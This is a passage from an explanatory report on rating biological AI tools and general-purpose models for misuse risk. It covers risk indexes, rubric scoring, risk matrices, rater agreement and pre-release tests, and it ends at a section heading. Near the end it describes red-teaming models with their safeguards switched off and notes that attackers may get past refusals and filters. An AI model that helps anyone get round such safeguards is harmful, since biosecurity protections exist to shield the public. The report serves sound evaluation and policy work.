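| Protein engineering | Design new proteins or improve existing ones |
| Small biomolecule design | Design small molecules, such as possible drugs |
| Genetic modification and genome design | Plan changes to genes or whole genomes |
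| Pathogen property prediction | Predict how a disease-causing microbe will behave |
| Immune system modelling and vaccine design | Predict immune responses and suggest vaccines |
| Host–pathogen interaction prediction | Predict how a microbe and its host affect each other |
| Experimental design, simulation and automation | Plan, simulate or run experiments |

The categories are defined by task rather than by pathogen, so a tool for an unfamiliar virus can still be classified. All eight include useful medical research, and a tool's category is a weak indicator of how dangerous it is.

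The team then found 1,131 unique tools from 76 countries. A literature search found 890, experts suggested another 196, and a targeted search added 45. The main literature search alone would have missed more than a fifth of the tools.

The team then narrowed the list to 367 tools that might have frontier capabilities, meaning they could be among the most advanced of their kind. From these it chose a "minimal set" of 57 tools from 24 countries, aiming for a mix of model designs, misuse-relevant capabilities and tasks within each category.

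Before scoring individual tools, the team studied when tools came out, where their developers worked and how much the field might change. It also mapped the "risk chain", the series of steps between wanting to cause harm and causing it, to see which steps a tool could make easier. This map partly addresses CLTR's worry about immature threat models, but it doesn't show which step is hardest for a real attacker.

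The team then assessed each of the 57 tools on two dimensions. The first was misuse-relevant capability, and the second was maturity and availability, meaning how well developed a tool is and how easily people can get it. Availability varies widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that Google DeepMind gives only selected researchers access to its protein design system AlphaProteo. Other developers let anyone download their tools' weights.

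Finally, the team combined the assessments into a composite score and used it to place each tool in one of three groups. The Index recommends action for red tools, case-by-case follow-up for amber tools, and no immediate action for the rest.

It makes sense to consider both capability and availability. A powerful tool is less worrying if only its developers can run it than if it is on a public website, and a tool with no misuse-relevant capability is harmless however many people have it. But one fault of a composite rating is that it can hide why a tool received it. Two amber tools might need quite different treatment if one is powerful but hard to get and the other is less capable but widely available, so anyone acting on the ratings should also ask for the separate scores.

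### What the Index found

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 tools were red and 15 were amber. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. Several of the red tools can help predict mutations that might let a pandemic pathogen evade immunity. Vaccine researchers also want to predict these mutations.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 61.5% of the tools with high misuse potential were fully open source, which works out at 8 of the 13. It also cites a separate survey of 375 biological tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards. The surveys covered different sets of tools, so we can't use the second to work out how many of the 13 had safeguards, but it suggests that safeguards are too rare to assume that a tool with high misuse potential has them.

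The 23% figure for red tools applies only to the tools the team scored, which it considered advanced and chose for variety rather than at random. The proportion among ordinary tools is probably much lower. However, more than 13 red tools may exist, because the team's preference for variety gave it a reason to leave out tools that closely resembled ones it had already picked. The 310 tools that made the first shortlist but not the second could include several that would have scored red.

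The Index doesn't name the tools it scored, according to Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a short paper from a weekend research competition. They assumed this was a deliberate precaution, which seems likely, since a list of the most dangerous free tools would help people who want to misuse them. Withholding the names also makes research harder. Manlangit and colleagues wanted to study how governments regulate protein engineering tools, the category in which they report that the Index found the most tools needing immediate action. Without the list, they had to build a substitute from Epoch AI's data, but their version left out influential protein models such as ESM3. Outside researchers who can't see the list will also struggle to check the ratings.

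RAND Europe and CLTR mostly rated tools after release. They found most of the tools in the scientific literature and scored each tool's existing availability. For the eight open-source red tools, the rating came too late to affect the decision to publish. Governments can still use the ratings to decide where to strengthen other defences, and a developer working on a similar tool can see what people can already do without the new tool.

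The ratings also go out of date quickly. Zakaria reports that most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. A similar wave of new tools could make much of the list obsolete within a couple of years. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and is developing a Risk Index Observatory to keep the ratings current. Eventually, automated web searches would find new tools in near-real time, a language model trained for the field would process their technical descriptions, and experts would review the tools that looked most worrying. The public would see summaries on a website, while trusted governments would get more detail.

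The Observatory could cut the time between a tool's release and its first rating from many months to perhaps a few days. That would help with hosted tools, whose developers could still restrict access. It would help less with open-weight tools, because people can usually already download the ones that a web search can find.

### Scoring the effect and the skill separately

RAND's Adeline E. Williams worked on a different kind of rubric, published in February 2026 as *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*. It covers the use of AI to modify certain capabilities of viruses. One score rates how much changing each of five biological functions would matter, and another rates the skill a person would need to make the change.

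The Index assesses what somebody could do with a given tool, while the risk-scoring method assesses how bad a given change to a virus would be and who could carry it out. An assessor could use both, first working out which functions a tool helps to change and then looking up how serious those changes are. The capability score would then depend less on an individual expert's sense of what sounds alarming.

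Effect and skill should be scored separately because averaging them can hide differences that matter for policy. Suppose one change would be disastrous but only a few laboratories could make it, while another would do moderate harm but a good student could make it. An average might rate the two equally. Yet a government worried about the disastrous change could concentrate on a few highly capable groups, whereas the moderate one would call for checks on many more users. The two scores also correspond roughly to Sandbrink's two worries, that AI could increase the worst harm anyone can do and that it could increase the number of people able to do harm.

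Some scores also go out of date faster than others. The effect of a change depends on biology, so new software doesn't alter it, but the skill required can fall whenever someone releases an easier tool or a better assistant. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) evaluated seven agents built on large language models and found that they could carry out initial interactions with biological tools, which could reduce the expertise a malicious user needs.

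Starting to use a tool falls far short of producing a working design with it, and Lee and colleagues want further tests of design. Even so, assessors should score the skill a tool requires assuming the user has help from a current AI agent.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) sorts biological AI capabilities into tiers of risk. Analyzing data and screening large collections of candidate molecules are in the low tier. AI that runs laboratory work by itself is in the high tier, because the risk grows with the system's autonomy rather than with the sophistication of any single output. An automated laboratory could do harm even with mediocre designs by testing many of them. A rubric for such systems therefore needs to rate how much they do without a person's approval, as well as the quality of their designs.

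The same taxonomy bases its tiers on how capability, accessibility and consequences interact, so a capability's tier depends on context. A developer rating a new protein design tool has to decide how people will get access to it and then rate the tool with that access, because there is no fixed rating for "protein design".

### Using the same criteria before release

RAND plans to include a calculator for developers in the Observatory. Before releasing a model, a developer could enter its characteristics and their deployment choices to get a calibrated estimate of the risk, along with pointers to voluntary safeguards and other help. RAND does not intend the result to serve as a safety certificate.

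A review before release can use much the same criteria as the Index, but the evidence is different. Reviewers of a published tool can read what independent scientists have found. Before release there may be no such work, so reviewers have to depend on the developer. However, the developer knows things that rarely appear in papers, such as exactly what is in the training data, which experiments failed and what the next version will do. If the developer shares this with outside experts in confidence, a review before release could be better informed than one done afterwards.

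The bigger change concerns availability, which the developer can still choose. They can run the assessment once for each form of release they are considering and see how much risk each one adds. Small academic groups with no biosecurity specialist are best placed to do this, since they may never have thought about misuse and would otherwise publish everything by habit.

A calculator's result depends on what the developer enters. A group that hasn't tested its model on viruses may sincerely report no relevant capability, and a group that is eager to publish may settle every uncertain answer in its own favor. Neither would learn much from a reassuring result. A worrying result is more informative, because developers have little reason to exaggerate the danger of their own tools. The calculator would therefore be more useful for finding tools that need an outside expert's review than for showing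 that a tool is safe.

### One tool under four forms of release

Suppose a vaccine institute has built StrainCast, a tool that predicts how well existing vaccines will work against future variants of a common virus. Vaccine makers could use it to update their products early. Someone hoping to find a variant that vaccines don't stop would want the same predictions.

The rubric below borrows the dimensions of the Global Risk Index, but the score levels and the rule for combining them are invented.

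| Score | Misuse-relevant capability | Maturity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No help to someone trying to cause serious harm | Nobody has tested the tool | Developer's staff only |
| 1 | Some help, but no more than existing tools give | Good results on a benchmark | Verified users of a hosted service |
| 2 | More help than existing tools give | An outside group has reproduced the results | Anyone, through a hosted service |
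| 3 | Help with something no existing tool can do | Laboratory tests confirm the results | Anyone can download the weights |

Assessors first combine maturity and availability into a single exposure score by taking the lower of the two, because a tool poses little danger to the public if it doesn't work or if nobody outside can use it. With an average, a high score on one criterion would make up for a zero on the other. The assessors then look up the rating.

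| | Exposure 0 | Exposure 1 | Exposure 2 | Exposure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability 0 | Green | Green | Green | Green |
| Capability 1 | Green | Green | Green | Amber |
| Capability 2 | Green | Amber | Amber | Red |
| Capability 3 | Amber | Amber | Red | Red |

The institute plans to publish StrainCast's weights. Two outside experts compare the tool with published ones and give it a 2 for capability because it does the same job noticeably better. It gets a 3 for maturity because the institute has checked the tool's predictions in the laboratory. Open weights score 3 for availability, so exposure is 3 and the rating is red.

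The institute then asks the experts to score StrainCast again, changing only the form of release.

| Form of release | Capability | Maturity | Availability | Exposure | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Red |
| Hosted, open to anyone | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Amber |
| Hosted, verified users only | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Amber |
| Internal use only | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Green |

StrainCast makes the same predictions in every row, but its rating ranges from red to green. Either hosted option would bring it down to amber. The shared colour doesn't make those options equally risky, because their exposure scores differ and only one involves checking who the users are. The green rating also doesn't mean that the institute should keep StrainCast to itself. The rubric measures risk and leaves out the benefit to vaccine makers, who would get none if the tool stayed in-house.

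Suppose the institute has only a good benchmark result and hasn't done its laboratory tests. Maturity drops to 1. Exposure under open weights is then also 1, and the rating is amber, the same as for a hosted service limited to verified users. The institute might wrongly conclude that it can safely publish the weights. Once they are public, any laboratory can test the predictions. If the predictions hold up, maturity rises to 3 and the rating becomes red, after copies have already spread around the world.

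For open weights, assessors should therefore score maturity at the level the tool is likely to reach, rather than its level on the day of the assessment. The problem was different for the Global Risk Index, because it described tools as they stood and the team could rescore them later. A developer can also rescore a tool after publishing its weights, but by then can do little about any risk the new score shows.

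The capability score can also change. If another group publishes an equally good tool the week before StrainCast's release, StrainCast no longer offers more help than existing tools, and its capability score falls to 1. Its rating would then be amber with open weights and green in either hosted form. This is correct for a measure of marginal risk, but it means that a rating needs a date and a list of the tools the experts used for comparison. The other group's tool may then deserve a closer look than StrainCast.

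This rubric leaves out the skill a user needs, which would complicate the comparison. A website is easier to use than a downloaded model, so opening a hosted service to everyone could put StrainCast within reach of more unskilled users than publishing the weights would, even though the hosted service scores lower for availability. The institute could reduce this risk by verifying users. AI agents also reduce the difference in difficulty, since an agent that can begin to operate biological tools may soon be able to handle the download too. If so, the institute should not count on the difficulty of running a downloaded copy as a safeguard.

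## How far can rubric scores be trusted?

StrainCast's red rating depended on two experts giving it a 2 for capability. Before acting on the rating, the institute should ask whether other experts would have given the same score and whether the rubric combines its scores sensibly.

### The case for structured judgement

With a rubric, assessors answer the same questions about every tool and write down a score and a reason for each answer. If two assessors disagree, a reader can see where, and someone else can score the tool again to check.

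None of this guarantees that the scores are accurate. There have been far too few biological attacks to check a biological rubric against, so the best evidence comes from fields where people eventually find out whether a judgement was right.

In a structured job interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers in the same way. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, estimated the correlation with job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Results varied a lot between workplaces. In roughly one workplace in ten, the correlation for structured interviews would be below 0.18, no better than the average for unstructured interviews.

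Structure also helps people combine evidence they already have. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues pooled 25 samples from 17 studies that compared a fixed formula with expert judgement. As far as possible, both used the same information about each candidate.

| Outcome to predict | Correlation, formula | Correlation, expert judgement |
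|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Student grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations well, and many had more information than the formulas used. They did worse than the formulas mainly because they weighed the same evidence differently from one candidate to the next. Many of the formulas had weights fitted to past results, which nobody can do for biological tools. But several gave every measure equal weight, and those also beat the experts.

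The evidence on predicting violence is closer to risk assessment, but for years it was poor. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (Viljoen, Vargen et al., 2021) found serious flaws in 89% of the 46 primary studies behind the belief that structured tools predict better than unstructured judgement. A later meta-analysis, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens et al., 2025), included only direct comparisons, covering 45,673 judgements in 31 studies. It still found that structured tools predicted offending significantly better.

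Even a better assessment method can produce flags that are wrong more often than right. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* cites findings that an average of 41% of people flagged by violence risk tools went on to offend violently, while 91% of low-risk ratings were correct. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of flags for biological AI tools, since dangerous ones are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tools are dangerous, and assessors using a rubric flag 80% of the dangerous tools and 20% of the harmless ones. They would flag 16 dangerous tools and 196 harmless ones, so only about 1 flag in 13 would be right. That error rate is acceptable if flagged tools are examined more closely, but not if they are banned without further review.

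Violent extremism is the nearest parallel, because it is rare and deliberate. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of rubrics for assessing the risk of it. None tested whether scores predicted later violence, because in every study the outcome was already known when the cases were scored. The reviewers still considered the rubrics useful as checklists, and it is reasonable to think a biological rubric would be too.

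### Adding and multiplying scores

Suppose assessors score two tools from 1 to 5. Tool A gets 5 for capability and 1 for availability, while tool B gets 3 for both.

| Rule | Tool A | Tool B | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| Multiply the scores | 5 | 9 | B |
| Take the higher score | 5 | 3 | A |

Rubric scores rank tools but don't measure how far apart they are. A 4 is higher than a 2, but not necessarily twice as high. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that addition and multiplication have no defined meaning on such a scale. People wouldn't multiply "high" by "moderate", but they do multiply 3 by 2 once the words have numbers attached. *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns* describes two standards that multiply row and column numbers to sort workplace hazards into groups.

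The right way to combine the scores depends on what the levels stand for. If risk is capability times availability, and each level means ten times as much as the one below, tool A's scores stand for 10,000 and 1, and tool B's for 100 and 100. Both products are 10,000, so adding the scores correctly gives a tie. If the levels are equal steps, multiplying the scores is correct and B is riskier. A rubric that doesn't define the size of its steps gives no reason to prefer either answer. Taking the higher score is wrong for these two criteria however the levels are defined, because it would give a harmless tool the top rating just for being easy to download.

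### Risk matrices and their critics

StrainCast's assessors avoided this arithmetic by looking up the rating in a table called a risk matrix. But Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that a typical risk matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one.

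Krisper retells an example from Cox and colleagues that uses an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. The standard classes both leaks as frequent but an ounce as negligible, so the first machine gets a medium rating and the second a high one. Over a week, the first machine leaks 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second.

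Matrices do worst when severe hazards are rare and mild ones are common. Suppose a matrix scores frequency and severity from 0 to 1, counts anything above 0.5 as high, and gives a medium rating when only one score is high. Suppose also that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a frequency of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 gets a medium rating, and its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.035. A hazard that scores 0.375 on both gets a low rating, but its risk is about 0.14, four times as large. Under these assumptions, every medium hazard has a lower risk than every low one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate. Biological tools could follow the same pattern if developers restricted their most capable tools and made the weaker ones freely available. Some developers do this, although most of the red tools in the Global Risk Index were fully open source.

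In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested Cox's warning on 12 infections that can spread through donated blood. The more severe infections tended to be rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, but the matrix still separated the medium risks from the low ones correctly. They produced a reversal only by generating extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. They concluded that matrices should "inform, but not drive" decisions. Their test was fairly easy, because none of the infections reached the high-risk bands and the low band alone covered a thousandfold range of risk.

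Risk matrices are popular partly because they seem easy to understand. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, in which matrices weren't always better than plain text. When the steps on a scale were unequal, labels that showed this helped people understand the matrix. If each level of a biological rubric means roughly ten times the risk of the level below, the axis labels should therefore show that.

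Krisper would drop matrices and estimate risks as ranges of real quantities. That works well for fuel leaks, which people can count, but less well for attacks, because attackers often know things that analysts don't. Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts therefore can't produce valid probabilities for what attackers will do. For a biological rubric, a matrix with clearly defined steps is probably better than precise numbers that nobody can justify.

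### Agreement between raters

If two experts often give the same tool different scores, its rating depends on who assessed it. The simplest check is to count how often they agree, but this can be misleading. Suppose two raters examine the same 50 tools and each flags 10 as dangerous, but both flag only 5 of the same tools. They agree on 40 of the 50 tools, or 80%, even though each rater did not flag half of the tools the other considered dangerous.

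| | Rater 2 flags | Rater 2 doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 flags | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater 1 doesn't flag | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The raters agree on 40 of the 50 tools, a raw agreement of 0.80. But they would often agree even if they flagged tools at random. Each flags a fifth of the tools, so by chance both would flag a tool 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the time, and neither would flag it 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

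κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.375 is modest. This describes the raters' agreement more fairly than 0.80 does, because they disagreed about 10 of the 15 tools that at least one of them flagged.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa widens when flags are rare. If each rater flagged 2 tools, with no overlap, raw agreement would rise to 0.92 while kappa fell slightly below zero. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) reports a similar gap for an AI judge that scored 57 medical interactions twice. It gave the same risk level 88% of the time, but kappa was only 0.16. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) explains that a similar pattern arose in its ratings of discussion messages because most messages got the same score, which left little variation to measure. A low kappa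 can therefore mean either that the raters are unreliable or that the sample contained too few unusual cases. People testing a biological rubric should include plenty of tools they expect to be borderline or dangerous, and publish the full table of ratings alongside kappa.

Experts can also disagree for reasons that more training won't fix. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports that only about 27% of the variation in three experts' ratings of AI responses reflected real differences between the responses. The rest came from disagreement between the raters and measurement error. The experts agreed least on the items with the highest stakes. They differed systematically because they held different views of what an AI system should do, so averaging their scores would have produced a number that none of them believed. Biosecurity experts could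 similarly divide over whether a tool that gathers public knowledge in one place adds to the danger. Rubric developers should settle that question in the text before anyone scores a tool.

Raters who agree in a trial may agree less in everyday use. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues found kappas of 0.76 to 0.93 for extremism rubrics in research settings, but values as low as 0.47 in one of the two field studies. An organisation that relies on a biological rubric should therefore have a second person rescore some of its real cases every year.

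### AI systems as graders

Because so few specialists are available, giving the rubric to a language model is appealing, and RAND's planned Observatory would use one for part of the work.

Rubric scores are more reliable for some questions than for others. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) used three AI judges to score the risks in 1,200 responses from six models. It measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also works with more than two raters. Alpha was between 0.53 and 0.71 for risks that judges could recognise from explicit wording, such as how a response expressed a dose. It was 0.31 for overconfident claims and 0.19 for high-alert medicines, both of which required clinical judgement. The overall risk score had an alpha of 0.48, which does not show how much agreement varied between risks.

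A biological rubric contains both factual questions and questions of judgement. An AI grader can probably find out whether a tool's weights are available to download, or whether a paper reports laboratory tests. A specialist should score whether the tool gives an attacker more help than existing tools, because that requires judgement.

Agreement within a panel of models is also weak evidence that the panel is right, because models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes. Their scores need checking against human experts, and how people check them affects the result. For *RubRIX* (2026), a rubric for AI responses to caregivers, three of the authors reviewed an AI grader's verdicts on 150 responses and judged 133 (89%) appropriate. Two outside researchers accepted 88%. But people who have already seen a plausible verdict may be inclined to accept it.

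*BIABench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents analyse biological images, used a stricter method. A cell biologist among the authors answered every rubric item without seeing the AI judge's decisions. The biologist's scores correlated with the judge's at only 0.54, even though the judge's were just 0.02 higher on average. A grader can therefore look accurate on average while often being wrong about individual cases. Those individual errors matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a particular tool.

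The check also revealed problems with the rubric. The biologist couldn't answer 13 of its 105 items in at least half the cases where they came up, often because the item didn't apply. Nearly every agent carried out and reported its analysis professionally, so items about professionalism did little to separate good work from bad. A trial of a biological rubric could expose similar items before anyone relied on the scores.

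An AI grader's scores can also depend on how a document is written. *Toward AI epidemiology* checked for this by giving its judge longer and shorter versions of the same answers, with the clinical content unchanged. Assessors could do the same with a developer's description of a tool. If the score for a criterion changes with length, a person should score that criterion instead.

### Other weaknesses and their remedies

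Many rubrics have vague score levels. Krisper cites a car safety standard in which one level covers situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year" and the next covers those that an average driver meets at least once a month. It is unclear which level covers a situation that they meet eight times a year. StrainCast's level 2 for capability, "more help than existing tools give", is no clearer. The institute could rewrite it as "makes at most half as many errors as the best public tool" and add an example of a tool at each level. It could then ask two people to score 20 tools and rewrite any level that they interpret differently.

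Cut-offs also mean that a small change in one score can flip the rating. Krisper notes that under the same car standard, lowering one borderline score can move a component out of the strictest safety class and halve the work of developing it, which is a strong incentive to argue the score down. Assessors should recalculate the rating with each doubtful score one level higher and one level lower, and report all the results. For example, StrainCast would be amber with a capability score of 1 and red with a 2 or a 3, so readers would know to examine the capability score.

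*Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* recommends using a matrix's colours to inform decisions, rather than as clear-cut rules. However, evidence from Kuncel and colleagues suggests that experts who freely overrule a formula usually make it less accurate. Kuncel and colleagues also note that people are good at collecting information, so a sensible compromise is to have experts gather more evidence on borderline tools and then apply the rubric again.

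Developers who score their own tools have an interest in the result, which could bias their scores. Research on predicting violence provides good evidence of a similar bias. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) compared studies by the designers of risk assessment tools with studies by independent researchers. The odds ratio, a measure of accuracy where 1 is no better than chance, was 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in the independent ones. None of the 25 studies with a designer or translator among the authors disclosed the conflict of interest. Designers may have applied their tools more carefully than other people did, so bias may not explain the whole gap.

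This finding applies most directly to organisations that test their own rubrics, but developers who rate their own models have a similar motive. They should record the evidence for each score, state who assigned it, and have an outsider rescore at least the criteria that determine the rating.

Once developers know the criteria, they can also design their tools to score well. A group could split one powerful tool into two weaker ones that each score amber, or describe its tool in ways that make the capability sound ordinary. StrainCast's rubric gives untested tools a lower maturity score, which rewards developers for skipping laboratory tests. Assessors can counter splitting by scoring tools together if people are likely to use them together. They can remove the reward for skipping tests by treating missing evidence as a reason for a higher score. They can also publish the criteria but keep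 some test questions private, so that developers can't tune a model to the exact test.

### When the ratings are secret

RAND Europe and CLTR withheld the names of the tools in the Global Risk Index, probably to prevent misuse. As a result, the ratings are hard for outsiders to check, and a developer may never learn that its tool was rated red.

Assessors can allow much of this checking without publishing names. They can publish the rubric, the spread of scores and the agreement between raters, and tell each developer its rating privately. A second team with security clearance could rescore a random sample of the tools and publish only the kappa. The assessors could also publish full worked ratings for a few harmless tools to show how they apply the criteria.

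Withholding the tools' names also gives only limited protection. If the rubric is public, a skilled person can apply it to tools that anyone can download and make their own rough list. But that takes time and expertise, so withholding the names still makes misuse harder for people who lack either.

### What a manager can do with a score

Even an accurate rating may not be enough for a biosecurity manager to decide what to do. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (Walsh, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that makes one step towards an attack easier. One can reasonably conclude that the chatbot increases the risk, but a manager can't judge whether the increase is acceptable without knowing how large it is.

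Walsh tried to quantify the risk using an OpenAI experiment in which 100 people answered five tasks about the stages of creating a biological threat. Half had a chatbot and the internet, and half had only the internet. Experts marked the answers out of ten for accuracy. Walsh used the marks as a proxy for the chance of completing each stage and multiplied the five together, which gave an average chance of success of 0.5% without the chatbot and 1.7% with it. For an imaginary attack that would kill 100,000 people, the expected deaths were 500 without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

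OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, which weakens the case for acting on the extra 1,200 deaths. Multiplying five stages magnifies small differences, so an average improvement of about 28% at each stage more than triples the final figure. Walsh also acknowledged that writing a plan is different from carrying it out, and the death toll was hypothetical. The calculation shows how much a manager would need to know, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous chatbots are, and they have improved greatly since then.

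Walsh instead proposes rating each stage of an attack as low, medium or high and asking whether AI changes the rating. Help with a stage that is already easy matters less than help with one that stops most people. The ratings are relative, so they show a manager where AI matters most but not how large the total risk is.

Better measurements would narrow the uncertainty, but Walsh argues that nobody should create and test highly harmful agents just to find out how accurately an AI tool predicts them. A health ministry with enough staff to examine only five tools can still use relative ratings to choose them. To decide whether to withdraw even the worst of them from vaccine researchers, it would also need an estimate of the tool's benefits, which Walsh considers about as hard to quantify as the risk.

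## What is tested in a general-purpose model before release?

To rate how much AI helps with each stage of an attack, as Walsh proposes, assessors need evidence of what a model can do. With a general-purpose model, they can collect much of this evidence themselves by giving the model questions and tasks before anyone outside has access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts biological tests into benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled studies of uplift. In red-teaming, people probe a model freely and adapt to its answers, often while playing an attacker.

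The Forum's benchmarks include knowledge questions, tasks for AI agents and checks on whether a model refuses harmful requests. Because these measure such different things, tests are better grouped into five types: knowledge questions, agent tasks, probing by experts, controlled trials of uplift, and tests of safeguards. The Forum divides the making and use of a biological weapon into six stages, from the first idea to amplifying the harm, and a model could be strong at one stage and useless at the next.

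### Knowledge questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. According to SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, the test covers methods that people could use for good or harm and leaves out overtly hazardous material. A high score is therefore indirect evidence of danger. It shows that a model has the kind of knowledge an attacker would need.

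Each question lists several statements, and the model has to pick out the true ones. Under exact-match scoring, it gets credit only if it chooses every correct statement and no incorrect one. If a question has five statements and A, C and D are correct, a model gets no credit for choosing A and C, or for choosing A, C, D and E. Random guessing on such a question succeeds once in 32 tries, compared with once in five for an ordinary multiple-choice question with five options.

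Exact-match scoring also widens the gaps between test-takers. If mistakes are independent, a model that judges each of five statements correctly 90% of the time gets 0.9⁵ = 59% of the questions right, while an expert who is correct 74% of the time gets 22%. The model's score is almost three times the expert's, although it judges only about a fifth more statements correctly. Exact-match scoring is a better guide than per-statement accuracy to work that a single mistake would ruin, but a worse one to work in which people can notice a mistake and try again.

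The comparison with experts depends on how testers set the baseline. For several of these benchmarks, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). A working virologist can spend a week on a question and consult colleagues, so the baseline probably understates what experts can do.

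In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A later OpenAI model scored 52% on the VCT and beat every expert who had taken it, SecureBio reports. Testers can still use the VCT to rank models above that level, but they have no human score to help them interpret further gains.

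A low score can be more informative than a high one, because a model that can't answer the questions can't give the answers to a user. This holds only if the testers worked hard at elicitation, which means using good prompts, suitable tools and enough attempts to bring out the model's full ability. A high score doesn't show whether a beginner could get the same answers from the model or use them in a laboratory.

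### Tasks for AI agents

An AI agent carries out a long task by using software tools and deciding its own next steps. SecureBio's ReproBAIT benchmark tests whether an agent can rebuild a biological AI tool from the scientific papers about it. The results also matter for assessing biological tools, because withholding a tool's weights while publishing its methods gives less protection if agents can reliably rebuild it.

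Other agent tasks simulate laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a simulation by Sequitur Research that would correspond to several weeks of laboratory work. GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no human help once a run began. OpenAI had not yet decided how good a result would have to be to cause concern.

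Agent tasks test whether a model can complete a whole job, including tedious steps and error recovery, which a list of questions cannot test. But they are limited to work that a computer can simulate or check, and a successful result may be of little use to an attacker. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a version of the model without safeguards outscored all earlier models on one hazardous task, but its approach would have been inconvenient to carry out in practice.

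### Probing by experts

Benchmark writers can only test for dangers they have thought of. An expert talking with a model can follow up on a surprising answer and recognise a danger that nobody had anticipated.

Turner reports that OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might when looking for ideas. OpenAI kept the details secret because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas. Overall, the experts judged that the model struggled to combine known biological concepts into creative or novel threats.

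This result is only slightly reassuring. One truly dangerous answer is enough to show the developer that there is a problem, but when two experts get none, a third might still succeed with different questions. The exercise also simulated a beginner, so it gives little information about what a skilled attacker could get from the same model. Because the details are secret, other scientists can't check whether the two experts tried the right things.

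### Versions with and without safeguards

Most tests of ability use a version of the model without its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute runs its cyber tests with developers' filters switched off so that it can assess a model's maximum capability. With the safeguards on, testers can mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 36 of the other 60 correctly. If refusals count as wrong, it scores 36%. If testers exclude the refused questions, its refusal-corrected score is 60%. The 36% describes the help a user would get, while the 60% is a better estimate of what the model knows, as long as the refused questions were no harder than the rest.

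The information a model can provide without safeguards matters even if they block it in the public version, because attackers may find a way past them and developers sometimes relax them for trusted users.

Testers also need the version with safeguards, since that is what most people will use. They check whether it refuses harmful requests and still helps with harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would pass a test made up only of harmful requests but be useless to biologists. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark contains both kinds of request.

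A finished product usually has at least two layers of protection: trained refusals and filters. When the product blocks a request, the tester may not be able to tell which layer blocked it, and one layer could have stopped working without changing the result. Testers can find out by switching off the filters and leaving the trained refusals in place.

### How a controlled trial measures uplift

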